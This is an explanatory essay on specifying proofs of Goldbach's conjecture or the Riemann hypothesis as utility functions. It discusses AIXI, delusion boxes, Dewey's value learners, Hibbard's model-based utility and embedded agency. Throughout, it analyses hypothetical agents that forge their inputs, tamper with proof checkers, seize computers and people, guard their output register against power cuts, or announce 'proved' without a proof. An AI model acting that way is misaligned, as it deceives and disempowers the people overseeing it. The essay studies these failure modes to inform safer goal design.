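# Specifying mathematical goals as utility functions for agents

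## What is a mathematical goal, and why was it taken for an easy case?

A mathematical goal is one that concerns only mathematics, such as proving a theorem, finding a counterexample, or computing a number. People who study how to give machines goals have long used proving a famous unsolved conjecture as a stock example. Most of what people want from a machine is hard to state exactly; nobody has a precise test for a well-run city or a good education. But a fairly short program can check whether a text is a valid proof of a given statement, so a programmer who asks for a proof seems able to state exactly what would count as success. That may not be enough, because a machine might satisfy the written goal best by doing something nobody wanted, such as tampering with the proof checker or seizing other people's computers to search faster.

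### Agents and utility functions

In decision theory an agent is a system that has several actions open to it and takes one of them. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows for certain where an action will lead, so it multiplies the number of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

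EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The agent takes the action with the highest sum.

Suppose U is 1 if somebody has proved the conjecture and 0 otherwise. An action with a 3% chance of leading to a proof then has an expected utility of 0.03, and an action with a 4% chance has 0.04. The agent takes the second action even if it bankrupts a university, because U depends only on whether the conjecture is proved. A degenerate strategy scores high on the written goal but either fails to achieve what the goal's author wanted or achieves it in a way the author would reject.

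Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a machine told to minimize human suffering in the third edition (2009) of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* (2011) reproduces the passage. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the machine's best action is to kill everyone as soon as possible. The word "suffering" is vague, but a perfect measure of suffering would lead to the same result, because the designer left out everything else that people care about. A proof checker removes vagueness, but it is much less clear whether it also helps when the designer leaves something out.

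### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, and sometimes make mistakes. A formal proof is a finite text that includes every step, so each line is either an axiom (a starting assumption from a fixed set) or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A typical rule permits the line "B" once the lines "A" and "if A then B" have appeared.

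A proof checker is a program that decides whether a text is a formal proof of a given statement. It goes through the text in order, checking that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the inference rules. If every line passes and the last line is the given statement, the checker accepts the text. Check(s, G) is 1 when the text s is a formal proof of the statement G, and 0 otherwise. The checks are mechanical and the text is finite, so the checker always finishes with an answer. In Lean, a program in which mathematicians write and check formal proofs, a small core called the kernel ultimately determines whether a proof is accepted.

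Finding a proof is harder than checking one, because the rules allow many possible next lines and don't indicate which ones lead to a proof. One crude method is to run the checker on every possible text in order of length, which will eventually find a proof if one exists. But an alphabet of 50 symbols yields 50¹⁰⁰ texts of just 100 characters, about 10¹⁷⁰, and the formal proof of a serious theorem is far longer than that. A worse problem is that the search runs forever when a statement has no proof, and a long run of failures doesn't show whether the proof is missing or just long. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that, for any consistent axioms that cover basic arithmetic, no program can take an arbitrary statement and always report correctly whether it has a proof.

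### Goldbach's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

Goldbach's conjecture, which goes back to a 1742 letter from Christian Goldbach to Leonhard Euler, is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 4 = 2 + 2, 10 = 3 + 7 and 100 = 3 + 97. A program can test any single even number in a finite number of steps by subtracting each smaller prime and checking whether the result is also prime. The conjecture therefore has the form "for every n, D(n)", where D is a property that a program can decide for each n.

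That form makes truth and falsity asymmetric. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number N is not the sum of two primes, and checking all the primes below N would show this. In principle, anyone could write out that check as a formal proof from very modest axioms. So if the conjecture is false, a refutation always exists, although N might be too large for anyone ever to reach.

If the conjecture is true, every even number passes its own test, but a finite proof has to cover infinitely many tests with a general argument. The usual axioms may not be enough for such an argument. Logicians call a statement independent of a set of axioms when the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, later refined by J. Barkley Rosser, showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some statements independent, including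 some of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the usual axioms. If it is, it must be true, because a counterexample would refute it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Number theorists care because the positions of the zeros govern how evenly the primes are spread among the whole numbers.

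No counting test is visible in any of this, yet the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of Goldbach's form. Jeffrey Lagarias found a version in 2002 that needs only school mathematics. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)

For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A single n for which the left side is larger would refute the hypothesis, and a calculation to enough decimal places would show this. The points about refutation and independence for Goldbach's conjecture therefore also apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

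According to Quanta Magazine, researchers gauge the difficulty of unsolved problems, including both conjectures, with the busy beaver game, a puzzle about how long computer programs can run before they stop. For Goldbach, a program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, halting at the first failure. The conjecture is true if and only if this program never halts. Among all programs of the same size that do halt, there is a maximum running time. Someone who knew it could run the Goldbach program for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that the conjecture is true. However, no general method computes these maximum running times, so the game doesn't provide a way around Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

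### Four things the request may mean

Someone who tells a machine to prove Goldbach's conjecture may want any of four things, each of which requires a different utility function.

The person may want the conjecture to be true, perhaps because a theorem of her own depends on it. No action can make it true or false. Or she may want a proof to exist in the abstract, meaning that some text s satisfies Check(s, G) = 1, whether or not anyone ever writes s. The axioms and rules determine whether such a text exists, so no action can change that either. The conjecture can be true without having a proof only if it is independent of the axioms.

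More often, the person setting the goal wants somebody to write a proof down. Writing a proof is an event that happens at a particular place and time, and an agent can cause it. A written proof of Goldbach's conjecture guarantees that a proof exists and, if the axioms are consistent, that the conjecture is true. But a proof could exist, or the conjecture could be true, without anyone having written a proof down.

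Or she may want people to understand why the conjecture holds. *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, an article in Scientific American, describes a coffee break at a Harvard workshop on artificial intelligence in October 2024. The mathematicians around the reporter agreed that they did not mind whether a human or a computer solved their favorite open problem, but they wanted to read the proof. This was only one group at one workshop. Still, a formal proof of ten million lines could pass every check without helping such readers understand the theorem, and a good prose argument can explain a theorem that nobody has yet formalized.

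People who call the goal exact usually have the checker in mind. Check(s, G) takes a text s and a statement G, and determines only whether s is a proof of G. The calculation doesn't use facts about the world such as where the text is, who can follow it, or what resources went into producing it.

### Where the example came from

Proving the Riemann hypothesis was an ambitious goal for artificial intelligence before it became a warning. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set four goals for the field to reach by 2001, according to a passage from Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography of him that appears in Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2024). He wanted programs that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, become world chess champion, write a poem accepted by the *New Yorker*, and pick stocks that beat the prime rate by half.

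The warning is named after Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. According to Russell and Norvig, Minsky once suggested that a program set to work on the Riemann hypothesis might seize "all the resources of Earth" to build supercomputers for the job. They conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owner only wants it to play chess or prove theorems. Their textbook gives one sentence to why an agent with such a harmless goal would seize resources, which needs a separate argument.

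The attribution to Minsky rests on other people's memories. The most precise account comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a mailing-list message of 27 February, Yudkowsky (2001) recalls that Minsky raised the scenario in a talk in the fall of 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. The idea is evidently older than the Riemann version. Luke Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* quotes the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler remembered Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the resources of the universe into computers to help it do so.

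Yudkowsky (2001) named the scenario the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a treatise on how to build machines that benefit people. His version is larger in scale than the textbook's. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material, killing everyone. The treatise's glossary credits a slightly differently worded version to Minsky, with the caveat "as I recall".

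Yudkowsky did not think the goal was safe to give a machine. He described two ways a machine could come to dismantle the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the first, the machine has benevolent goals overall and takes up the problem because a citizen asked, but fails to notice that doing so this way defeats the purpose. He thought a machine clever enough to do the dismantling was unlikely to make this mistake. In the second, a programmer makes the proof the machine's top-level goal, perhaps its only one, which he said would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". People who ask for a proof want it for further ends. Somebody has to be there to hear the answer, and nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. A programmer who copies only the request into the machine leaves all of this out.

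Some years later, cousin_it, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, put the example to the opposite use in a post called *How much friendliness is enough?* He started from Yudkowsky's view that safe AI requires solving two problems, which are to formalize a utility function whose fulfillment would be good for humanity and to guarantee mathematically that a machine keeps its goals through many rounds of rewriting itself. He accepted that someone must solve the problem of stable goals, but he doubted the need to formalize what is good for humanity. He asked why a machine designing a faster and more efficient airplane must know that humans dislike boredom.

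To make the point clearer, he compared two instructions for the machine. The first is to output a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without getting out of its box, meaning whatever confines it. The second is to do what humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" wants. This is Yudkowsky's term for, very roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In the essay that introduces the idea, he gives the example of a person who must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. She guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. She wants box A in one sense, but she wants box B in another sense, which Yudkowsky calls her volition.

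cousin_it asked which of the two instructions looks easier to formalize, adding that he was not calling the first one easy in absolute terms. The first is easier in one obvious respect, because a programmer can write Check(s, G) today and nobody can write down humanity's volition. But Check(s, G) covers only half of the first instruction. The other half, staying in the box, is a condition on what the machine does to its surroundings, and there is no proof checker for that.

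## What should the utility function score: the output, the observation or the world?

A programmer with a proof checker still has to decide what to apply it to. She can score the text the agent prints, the verdict the agent observes from a checker in its environment, or whether a proof exists anywhere in the physical world, no matter who wrote it. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture (G) or of its negation (¬G) would settle the question, so all three versions count either one as success.

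Scoring the output:

U(s) = 1 if Check(s, G) = 1 or Check(s, ¬G) = 1, otherwise 0

Scoring the observation:

U(o₁, …, oₜ) = 1 if one of the inputs o₁, …, oₜ reads "proof valid", otherwise 0

Scoring the world:

U(w) = 1 if some physical object in w carries a text s with Check(s, G) = 1 or Check(s, ¬G) = 1, otherwise 0

Here s is the text on the agent's output channel, o₁ to oₜ are the inputs the agent has received up to step t, and w is a complete history of the world. All three functions equal 1 if the agent finds a proof and prints it, and an honest checker reports back, but each function rewards different shortcuts.

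### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Much of the theory about these shortcuts starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each time step, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. It starts with no knowledge of what produces its inputs, so it considers every computer program that might be producing them. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. AIXI discards programs that contradict the inputs so far.

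AIXI then compares plans. A plan π lays down what to do after every possible series of inputs, and its value at step k is

V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (rₖ + … + rₘ)

where q runs over the surviving programs, m is the last step, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards that q would send back if the agent followed π. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, looks at what comes back, and repeats the calculation. This is the expected-utility sum with programs in the role of possible worlds.

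Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such an agent "dualistic" and compare it to a person playing a video game. The player affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only through the screen. Nothing in the game can tamper with his brain, so he never has to think about himself as one of its objects. AIXI also needs more computing power than anything it reasons about, because no computer can carry out its calculation, while every environment it considers is an ordinary program.

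Nobody can build AIXI, but it is useful for testing goals because it never miscalculates. If it does something terrible when given a goal, more intelligence won't fix the problem.

### Scoring the observation

In the observation version, the programmer installs a proof checker and connects it to the agent's input, and U gives 1 when the input shows the words "proof valid". This seems practical, but U also gives 1 if a screen shows those words without a proof.

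*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) splits the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and a "delusion box" between those events and the agent's input. The box applies a function d, which can turn any observation into any other, and the agent writes the code for d as part of its action. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged, but an agent that wants to see "proof valid" can replace it with a function that outputs "proof valid" for every input.

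Whether the agent would use such a box depends on how likely it thinks the box is to exist. Ring and Orseau begin with an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, as AIXI does. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it would get in that case without using the box. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least p per step, because the agent can set its own reward to 1 if the box exists. Not trying has an expected reward of at most p·r + (1 − p), which assumes a reward of 1 at every step if there is no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, it only needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

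Their goal-seeking agent is closer to the Goldbach case. Its utility depends only on its observations and can equal 1 at most once, and the value of success halves with each step. If the agent can fake the required observations in f steps or earn them honestly in n steps, it prefers the box when the chance p of a box exceeds 2^(f − n). Faking the words "proof valid" takes one step, so if an honest proof would take 21 steps, the threshold is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Any serious attempt at Goldbach's conjecture would take far more than 21 steps, so even a remote chance of a box would be enough for the agent to prefer it.

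The agent can prefer rewiring its screen to doing research even without a preference for speed. If it has a 3% chance of finding a proof and a 90% chance of successfully rewiring the screen, the observation version assigns an expected utility of 0.03 to research and 0.9 to rewiring. Harder conjectures widen this gap because they lower the chance of finding a proof.

Ring and Orseau argue for most of their results without fully proving them, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to become confident that the box exists. They also found that an agent that seeks observations it could not have predicted won't keep using the box, because a box it programs itself soon stops producing anything new. That agent has no particular interest in Goldbach's conjecture, though, so it doesn't help the programmer who wants a proof. According to a short reference entry called *Delusion Box*,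 Yudkowsky had argued before the box was proposed that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not learn what its users meant to teach it.

AIXI's position outside the world doesn't prevent this problem. Nothing can tamper with its calculations, but its inputs pass through the environment, and its actions can change anything there. The agent can leave the screen alone and corrupt the checker instead, by altering its program, bribing the technician who runs it, or replacing it with a machine that prints "proof valid" whatever it receives. Hibbard notes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that Hutter discussed agents that corrupt the source of their rewards in the environment. The observation version scores forging the input and corrupting its source equally highly, but a remedy for one may not prevent the other.

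### Dewey's reply: learn which utility function is right

One early fix is to make the utility function depend on the agent's actions as well as its inputs. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, describes a version by a contributor called Anja that scores the whole sequence of actions and observations. Such a function can give a low score to any history in which the agent reaches for the cable behind the screen. But according to the post, the programmer would have to write that prohibition perfectly, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. A function of the whole history can also just add up the rewards in it, in which case the agent still maximizes reward as before.

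Daniel Dewey went further in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward signal, can only produce agents whose goal is reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. His alternative, the value learner, is unsure which utility function is the right one. It has a set of candidates and a rule for how probable each candidate is, given a history h of actions and observations. It scores an action by

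EU(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

which averages over possible histories and, within each history, over the candidate utility functions.

A made-up Goldbach case with two candidate utility functions illustrates this. Candidate A gives 1 to histories in which the agent's actions and inputs together show that somebody wrote a valid proof. Candidate B gives 1 to any history in which the screen reads "proof valid". The programmer's rule gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05. A history in which the agent rewires the screen scores 0.05, because it satisfies only B. A history with a real proof and a screen that correctly reads "proof valid" scores 1. If research has a 10% chance of success, its expected score is 0.10, which is higher than the forgery's 0.05. If the chance is only 3%, its expected score is 0.03, and the forgery scores higher. A small probability on the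 wrong candidate can therefore make forgery score higher than research when the real task is very hard.

Another LessWrong post, *value learners and wireheading*, examines why Dewey's agent doesn't benefit from the usual kind of tampering. (Wireheading means seizing one's own reward signal. It is named after rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.) The rule that turns a history into probabilities is an abstract calculation, so overwriting the memory cell where the machine stores those probabilities doesn't change the rule's result for a history that includes the overwriting.

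The agent can still influence which history comes about. It scores each future with the candidate utility functions that would be probable in that future, so it can gain by arranging evidence for a candidate that is easy to satisfy. For example, if the rule treats the programmer's word as evidence, the agent could gain by persuading her to say that she only ever cared about the screen. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) discusses a broader problem of inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, and notes that Armstrong calls one case of it "motivated value selection". Dewey's reply therefore assumes that somebody can write down in advance what counts as evidence about the right goal, and that the agent can't gain by manufacturing that evidence.

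### Hibbard's reply: score a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) describes an agent that first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He cares about the state of the dogs, which he infers from what he has seen and heard, so he has no reason to want a false picture of them.

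In the formal version, the agent picks the single program q that best explains its history, weighing how well the program fits against how simple it is. The program has internal states that the agent may never observe directly. If z is a possible history of those hidden states, the utility of the observed history h is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In the Goldbach case, z might include whether the printout in the next room contains a proof. If the agent has rewired its screen, h records the rewiring, so "proof valid" on the screen is no evidence of a proof. The probability of a proof stays low, and so does u(h).

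Hibbard tested the idea on a toy world small enough to work through completely. It has three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the old value of s, and v takes the old value of r. The switch s turns on if the old values of r and v differed and off if they matched, except that 1% of the time it does the opposite. Two sensors show s and v. The agent earns 1 at each step if it correctly guesses r, which no sensor shows. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both sensors with any values.

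While its sensors work, the agent has just seen s, so it knows what r will be next. If it overwrites them, it has to continue the pattern from memory and can't see when s deviates from it. After 69 steps without working sensors, there is only an even chance that the pattern has run undisturbed. Overwriting the sensors therefore lowers the agent's expected score, and Hibbard proved that the agent won't overwrite them once it has learned the right model. An agent that earned points for particular sensor readings would overwrite its sensors at once.

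Hibbard is careful not to claim too much, since he gives two worked examples and no general proof for a broad class of agents. The argument also requires a world that is not fully predictable, because an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world gains nothing by continuing to observe it. The agent has to learn a good model first, so it spends an initial training period under a separate utility function that rewards learning. In his short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

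For a mathematical goal, the bigger assumption is that the utility function will pick out the right structure in the agent's model. The programmer writes the function before the agent has learned anything, so she can only supply a description and hope that it matches one structure in the finished model. In the toy world the description is "the environment variable that no sensor shows", and exactly one variable fits. Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match nothing, or several things. It may also match the wrong thing. If the description matches the verdict lamp on the checker, the agent will have an accurate belief about the lamp and will still break into the checker to turn it on. A model-based utility function removes the agent's reason to forge its own inputs, but it doesn't protect the checker when the function scores the checker itself.

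Hibbard's later book offers a remedy for a similar problem, where an agent changes the people whose judgments supply its values. The agent's utility function evaluates outcomes at one time from the standpoint of humans at another time, so the agent gains nothing by altering its future judges. The programmer can do the same more easily with a proof checker, by scoring tomorrow's text with the checker as it is defined today instead of with whatever machine is called the checker tomorrow. Check(s, G) already works this way because it is a mathematical function.

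### Scoring the world

The world version uses this function to score whether the world contains an object that carries a text s with Check(s, G) = 1 or Check(s, ¬G) = 1. Lamps, screens and verdicts add no utility. An agent that considers forging a verdict will predict a world with a forged verdict and no proof, and will give that plan a utility of 0. This holds even if the agent doesn't need to observe anything further, so unlike Hibbard's toy example, it doesn't depend on the value of good sensors.

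The same idea can be built into AIXI directly. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* proposes replacing the rewards with U(q, a), where q is the program that might be running the world and a is the sequence of the agent's actions. U can then depend on everything that happens inside q, including events the agent never sees. The post concludes that the agent is in no danger of wireheading. But U must then determine, for an arbitrary program, whether the world it describes contains a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

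Deciding whether the world contains a proof is harder than running Check. A proof can be ink on paper, charges in a memory chip or grooves in a stone, all of which are arrangements of particles in a detailed physical model. The function needs a decoding rule D that turns a piece of matter into a text before Check can run, just as a goal about diamonds needs a rule for what counts as a diamond. If D recognizes only ink on paper, a proof on a disk doesn't count until somebody prints it, which does little harm. If U accepts any decoding rule at all, every big enough heap of sand contains a proof, since some rule maps its grains to the right letters. The world version would then equal 1 as soon as a proof exists in the abstract, and the agent would have nothing to do.

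Even a sensible D leaves odd cases. In an infinite universe with enough randomness, every finite text occurs somewhere, including every proof, so U would be 1 before the agent started. The programmer can add "on Earth, within the next ten years", but then the agent's model has to contain something that the function can identify as Earth. An agent might also fill warehouses with unchecked candidate texts. If one of them happens to be a proof, U is 1, although nobody knows which one.

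Hibbard distinguishes environments that the designer knows completely, such as chess, from those the designer knows only in part, such as the physical world. The world version of the Goldbach goal has elements of both, because the programmer knows everything about Check but little about how the agent will come to represent paper.

The LessWrong post *Genies and wishes in the context of computer science* avoids the difficulty by keeping the search inside a limited model. It describes how a researcher could specify a biological model, define which outcomes are good, and have an optimization program look for chemicals that produce them. The program can give unexpected results, but the author thinks stories about wish-granting genies won't help anyone predict them.

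In the discussion below the post, a reader suggested a goal that isn't limited in this way, which was to find a proof of some theorem with the option of using resources in the external world. Someone objected that a proof isn't a known state of the world. The designer can't describe the finished proof in advance, because finding it is the whole task. She can describe a checker that outputs "proof valid", so the easy way to write the goal is to put a checker in the world model and make that output the goal. The agent's obvious plan is then to interfere with the checker. The same person added that honest research is harder to plan, because the agent can't foresee what text it will eventually give the checker.

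The last point is weaker than it looks. People look up telephone numbers they don't know, and an agent can assign a 3% chance of success to a line of research without knowing how the proof will go. Tampering also doesn't help under the world version as written above, because only a real proof scores. But the reply does point to a likely mistake. A designer who sets out to score the world will be tempted to use the lamp as a stand-in, because "the lamp on this machine is green" is easy to find in a learned model and "a proof exists" is hard to find. The agent will then have the same reason to tamper as under the observation version.

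### Scoring the output

The output version needs none of this machinery, because Check is part of the definition of U. Destroying every physical proof checker wouldn't change the value of Check(s, G) for any text s, just as breaking a calculator doesn't change the value of 7 × 8.

For an agent that stands outside its world, the argument can be made exact. Let a single text be the agent's only action, and give it AIXI's weights over programs. The value of printing s is then

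Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · U(s) = U(s) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

because U(s) is the same number whichever program runs the world. The sum on the right doesn't depend on s. The agent's beliefs about the world therefore cancel out of the comparison, and the only thing that separates one text from another is whether it is a proof. Nothing about computers, checkers or people can make one output better than another.

If the output channel holds at most L characters, an agent with unlimited computing power can try every text up to that length and print one that passes. If none passes, they all score 0, and the formula doesn't determine which one the agent prints. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties in alphabetical order, so an agent using their rule would print the first text in that order. That text would be useless to the programmer, but there would be no reason to expect it to cause harm. A different rule for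 ties could produce something worse.

A real machine has to run an implementation of Check in its own memory to determine which texts pass. Two programs that do this can look similar but behave differently. One generates texts, runs Check on each, and prints the first that passes. The other predicts the effects of its actions and chooses whichever action will put a 1 in the memory cell labeled RESULT. This second program has the same goal as the observation version, except that it scores a memory cell instead of the screen. Writing a 1 directly into the cell would satisfy that goal just as well as finding a proof would.

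The simple search program doesn't evaluate possible effects on the world. It is also limited to the processor and memory it was given, which aren't enough to find a proof of a serious theorem because there are too many possible texts to search.

### When the agent is part of the world

The machine's output channel has to be a physical part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant contrast the video-game player with an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts on. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. It is smaller than its environment, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it. For the Goldbach agent, "the text on the output channel" therefore refers to a pattern of charges in a particular piece of hardware.

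If the agent knows about that hardware and plans with it, the output version becomes a small-scale case of the world version, in which U is 1 if the register contains a valid proof when the programmer reads it. A fake proof in the register still scores 0. But the agent no longer has to do the mathematics itself. It can break into a data center and run the search there, or get human mathematicians to write the proof, and then copy the result into the register. It also has a reason to stop anyone from cutting the power or clearing the register before the programmer reads it. And if a technician replaces the memory board, the utility function has to specify whether the new board is still the output channel, which is the same matching problem as in the world version.

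The agent's own copy of Check is physical too, so the agent could edit it to accept any text. Hibbard shows that, under some usual assumptions, his agents won't choose to change their own utility functions. An agent that judges the edit by its present function predicts a register full of rubbish and a score of 0. That protects Check against the agent's deliberate choices, but not against a hardware fault, an intruder or an edit whose effects the agent fails to foresee.

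Ring and Orseau take up this situation in the second half of their paper, where the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Their reward-seeking agent can set its own reward to 1 forever, as long as nothing changes the program that does this. They argue that, in a simplified case, it behaves optimally by acting exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its original code. The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict. It might first find a safe state and use the delusion box there, and they suggest that it could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. An agent that can get its 1 only once needs lasting safety less than one that collects rewards forever, but it still has to survive until the proof is in place.

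An agent that leaves itself out of its model can also fail. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* remarks in a footnote that an agent built only to maximize expected reward may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. An AIXI-like Goldbach agent couldn't represent the fact that a certain cable feeds its own processor, so it might cut the cable for its copper. Including the agent's hardware in the model fixes this, but it also lets the agent see its register and power supply as things worth controlling.

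Self-knowledge can also make the expected-utility formula undefined. The formula needs P(o | a) for every action. If an embedded agent becomes certain that it won't take some action, that action has probability 0, and the usual definition of conditional probability gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better, and otherwise it takes the $10.

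Suppose the agent proves that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 0. It then takes the $5, which makes "the agent takes the $10" false. In logic, a false statement implies anything, including that taking the $10 yields 0. Löb's theorem turns this seemingly circular reasoning into a valid proof, and an agent of this design that searches long enough will always take the $5. Other designs may avoid this trap, but Demski and Garrabrant consider the general problem of how an agent should reason about actions it can prove it won't take to be open. A Goldbach agent that models itself would face the same problem when it asks what would happen if it printed a different text.

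The table sets each version beside the shortcut that it rewards.

| What U scores | What earns the 1 | Degenerate strategy | Assumption under which that strategy disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A valid proof on the output channel | Taking over outside machines or people to fill the register, and guarding it | The agent's only action is to print a text, and its hardware lies outside the world it reasons about |
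| Observation | An input that reads "proof valid" | Forging the input or tampering with the checker | The agent can't influence the checker or anything between the checker and its input |
| World | A physical object that carries a valid proof | Satisfying a bad description of "a proof", such as a lamp or a heap of sand | The description matches written proofs in the learned model and nothing else; seizing computers to find a real proof still pays |

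## Can an agent act on a preference that a conjecture be true?

No action can change whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, but a programmer who cares about the truth itself can still write it down as a utility function:

U = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, otherwise 0

If G is the conjecture, the expected utility of an action a is P(G | a), the probability of G if the agent takes a. An agent that knew every consequence of its axioms would assign G the same probability, either 1 or 0, whatever action it considered. This holds even if G is independent of the axioms, because an independent G must be true. The agent would therefore be indifferent between all actions, including proving theorems.

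Real agents haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know, so they face logical uncertainty. Such an agent might give G a probability of 0.9 because every even number tested so far has passed, and it can reasonably act on that probability. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a toy universe in which option 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other choice yields 5. An agent that is 90% sure of consistency expects 9 from option 1 and chooses it.

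In that universe, the mathematical fact determines which action has higher utility, whereas under the truth-based U it raises or lowers the utility of every action together. The agent therefore has a reason to prefer one action only if P(G | a) differs between actions, which can happen because an agent's own behavior may be evidence about mathematics.

### Managing the news

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for G. From its past record, it expects to announce "proved" in 30% of the cases where G is true and in 1% of the cases where G is false. Then

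P(G | announcement) = 0.9 · 0.3 / (0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.01) = 0.270 / 0.271 ≈ 0.996

P(G | silence) = 0.9 · 0.7 / (0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.99) = 0.630 / 0.729 ≈ 0.864

Under evidential decision theory, an agent maximizes expected utility conditional on its action. Such an agent announces "proved" without having a proof, because its expected utility is 0.996 if it makes the announcement and 0.864 if it doesn't. It picks the action it would be happiest to hear about, which philosophers call managing the news.

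Honest research does worse by the same standard. If the agent commits to looking for a proof and reporting truthfully, its probability that the conjecture is true ends up at 0.996 with probability 0.271 and at 0.864 with probability 0.729. These average to 0.9, the probability it started with, because an agent can't expect an investigation to raise its probability on average. So an evidential agent with this utility function has no reason to do mathematics and some reason to lie about it.

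A causal decision theorist instead evaluates an action by what it would bring about. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three ways for two propositions to be independent. They are causally independent if the truth of one has no causal influence on the truth of the other, probabilistically independent if conditioning on one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and logically independent if all four combinations of true and false are possible. The announcement and G are causally independent but not probabilistically independent. They aren't logically independent either, since either G or its negation is impossible. A causal agent considers only causal influence, so it assigns G a probability of 0.9 whether it announces or stays silent. If announcing costs a cent, it stays silent, and it won't do any research either.

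In the news example, an agent that can see it has no proof should take that into account, because its 30% and 1% come mostly from announcements that followed a proof. If an announcement without a proof is equally likely whether G is true or false, it is no evidence about G. An agent that works out that it will always announce should also change both rates to 100%. Announcing then leaves the probability of G at 0.9, and the probability of G given silence is undefined because silence has probability 0. The trick works only for an agent whose estimate of its own habits lags behind its actual decision rule, which could easily happen if it estimates them from old records.

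Some recent theory keeps the evidential link by design. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that belongs to the universe it predicts updates its beliefs about that universe on its own actions as well as its observations. Its action therefore affects its predictions causally, within each candidate universe, and evidentially, by shifting belief between candidates. If the candidates tie its announcements to the truth of G, the evidential effect produces the 0.996. Repeated decisions complicate this. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter found two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to an agent that alternates between acting and observing, but only one for causal decision theory.

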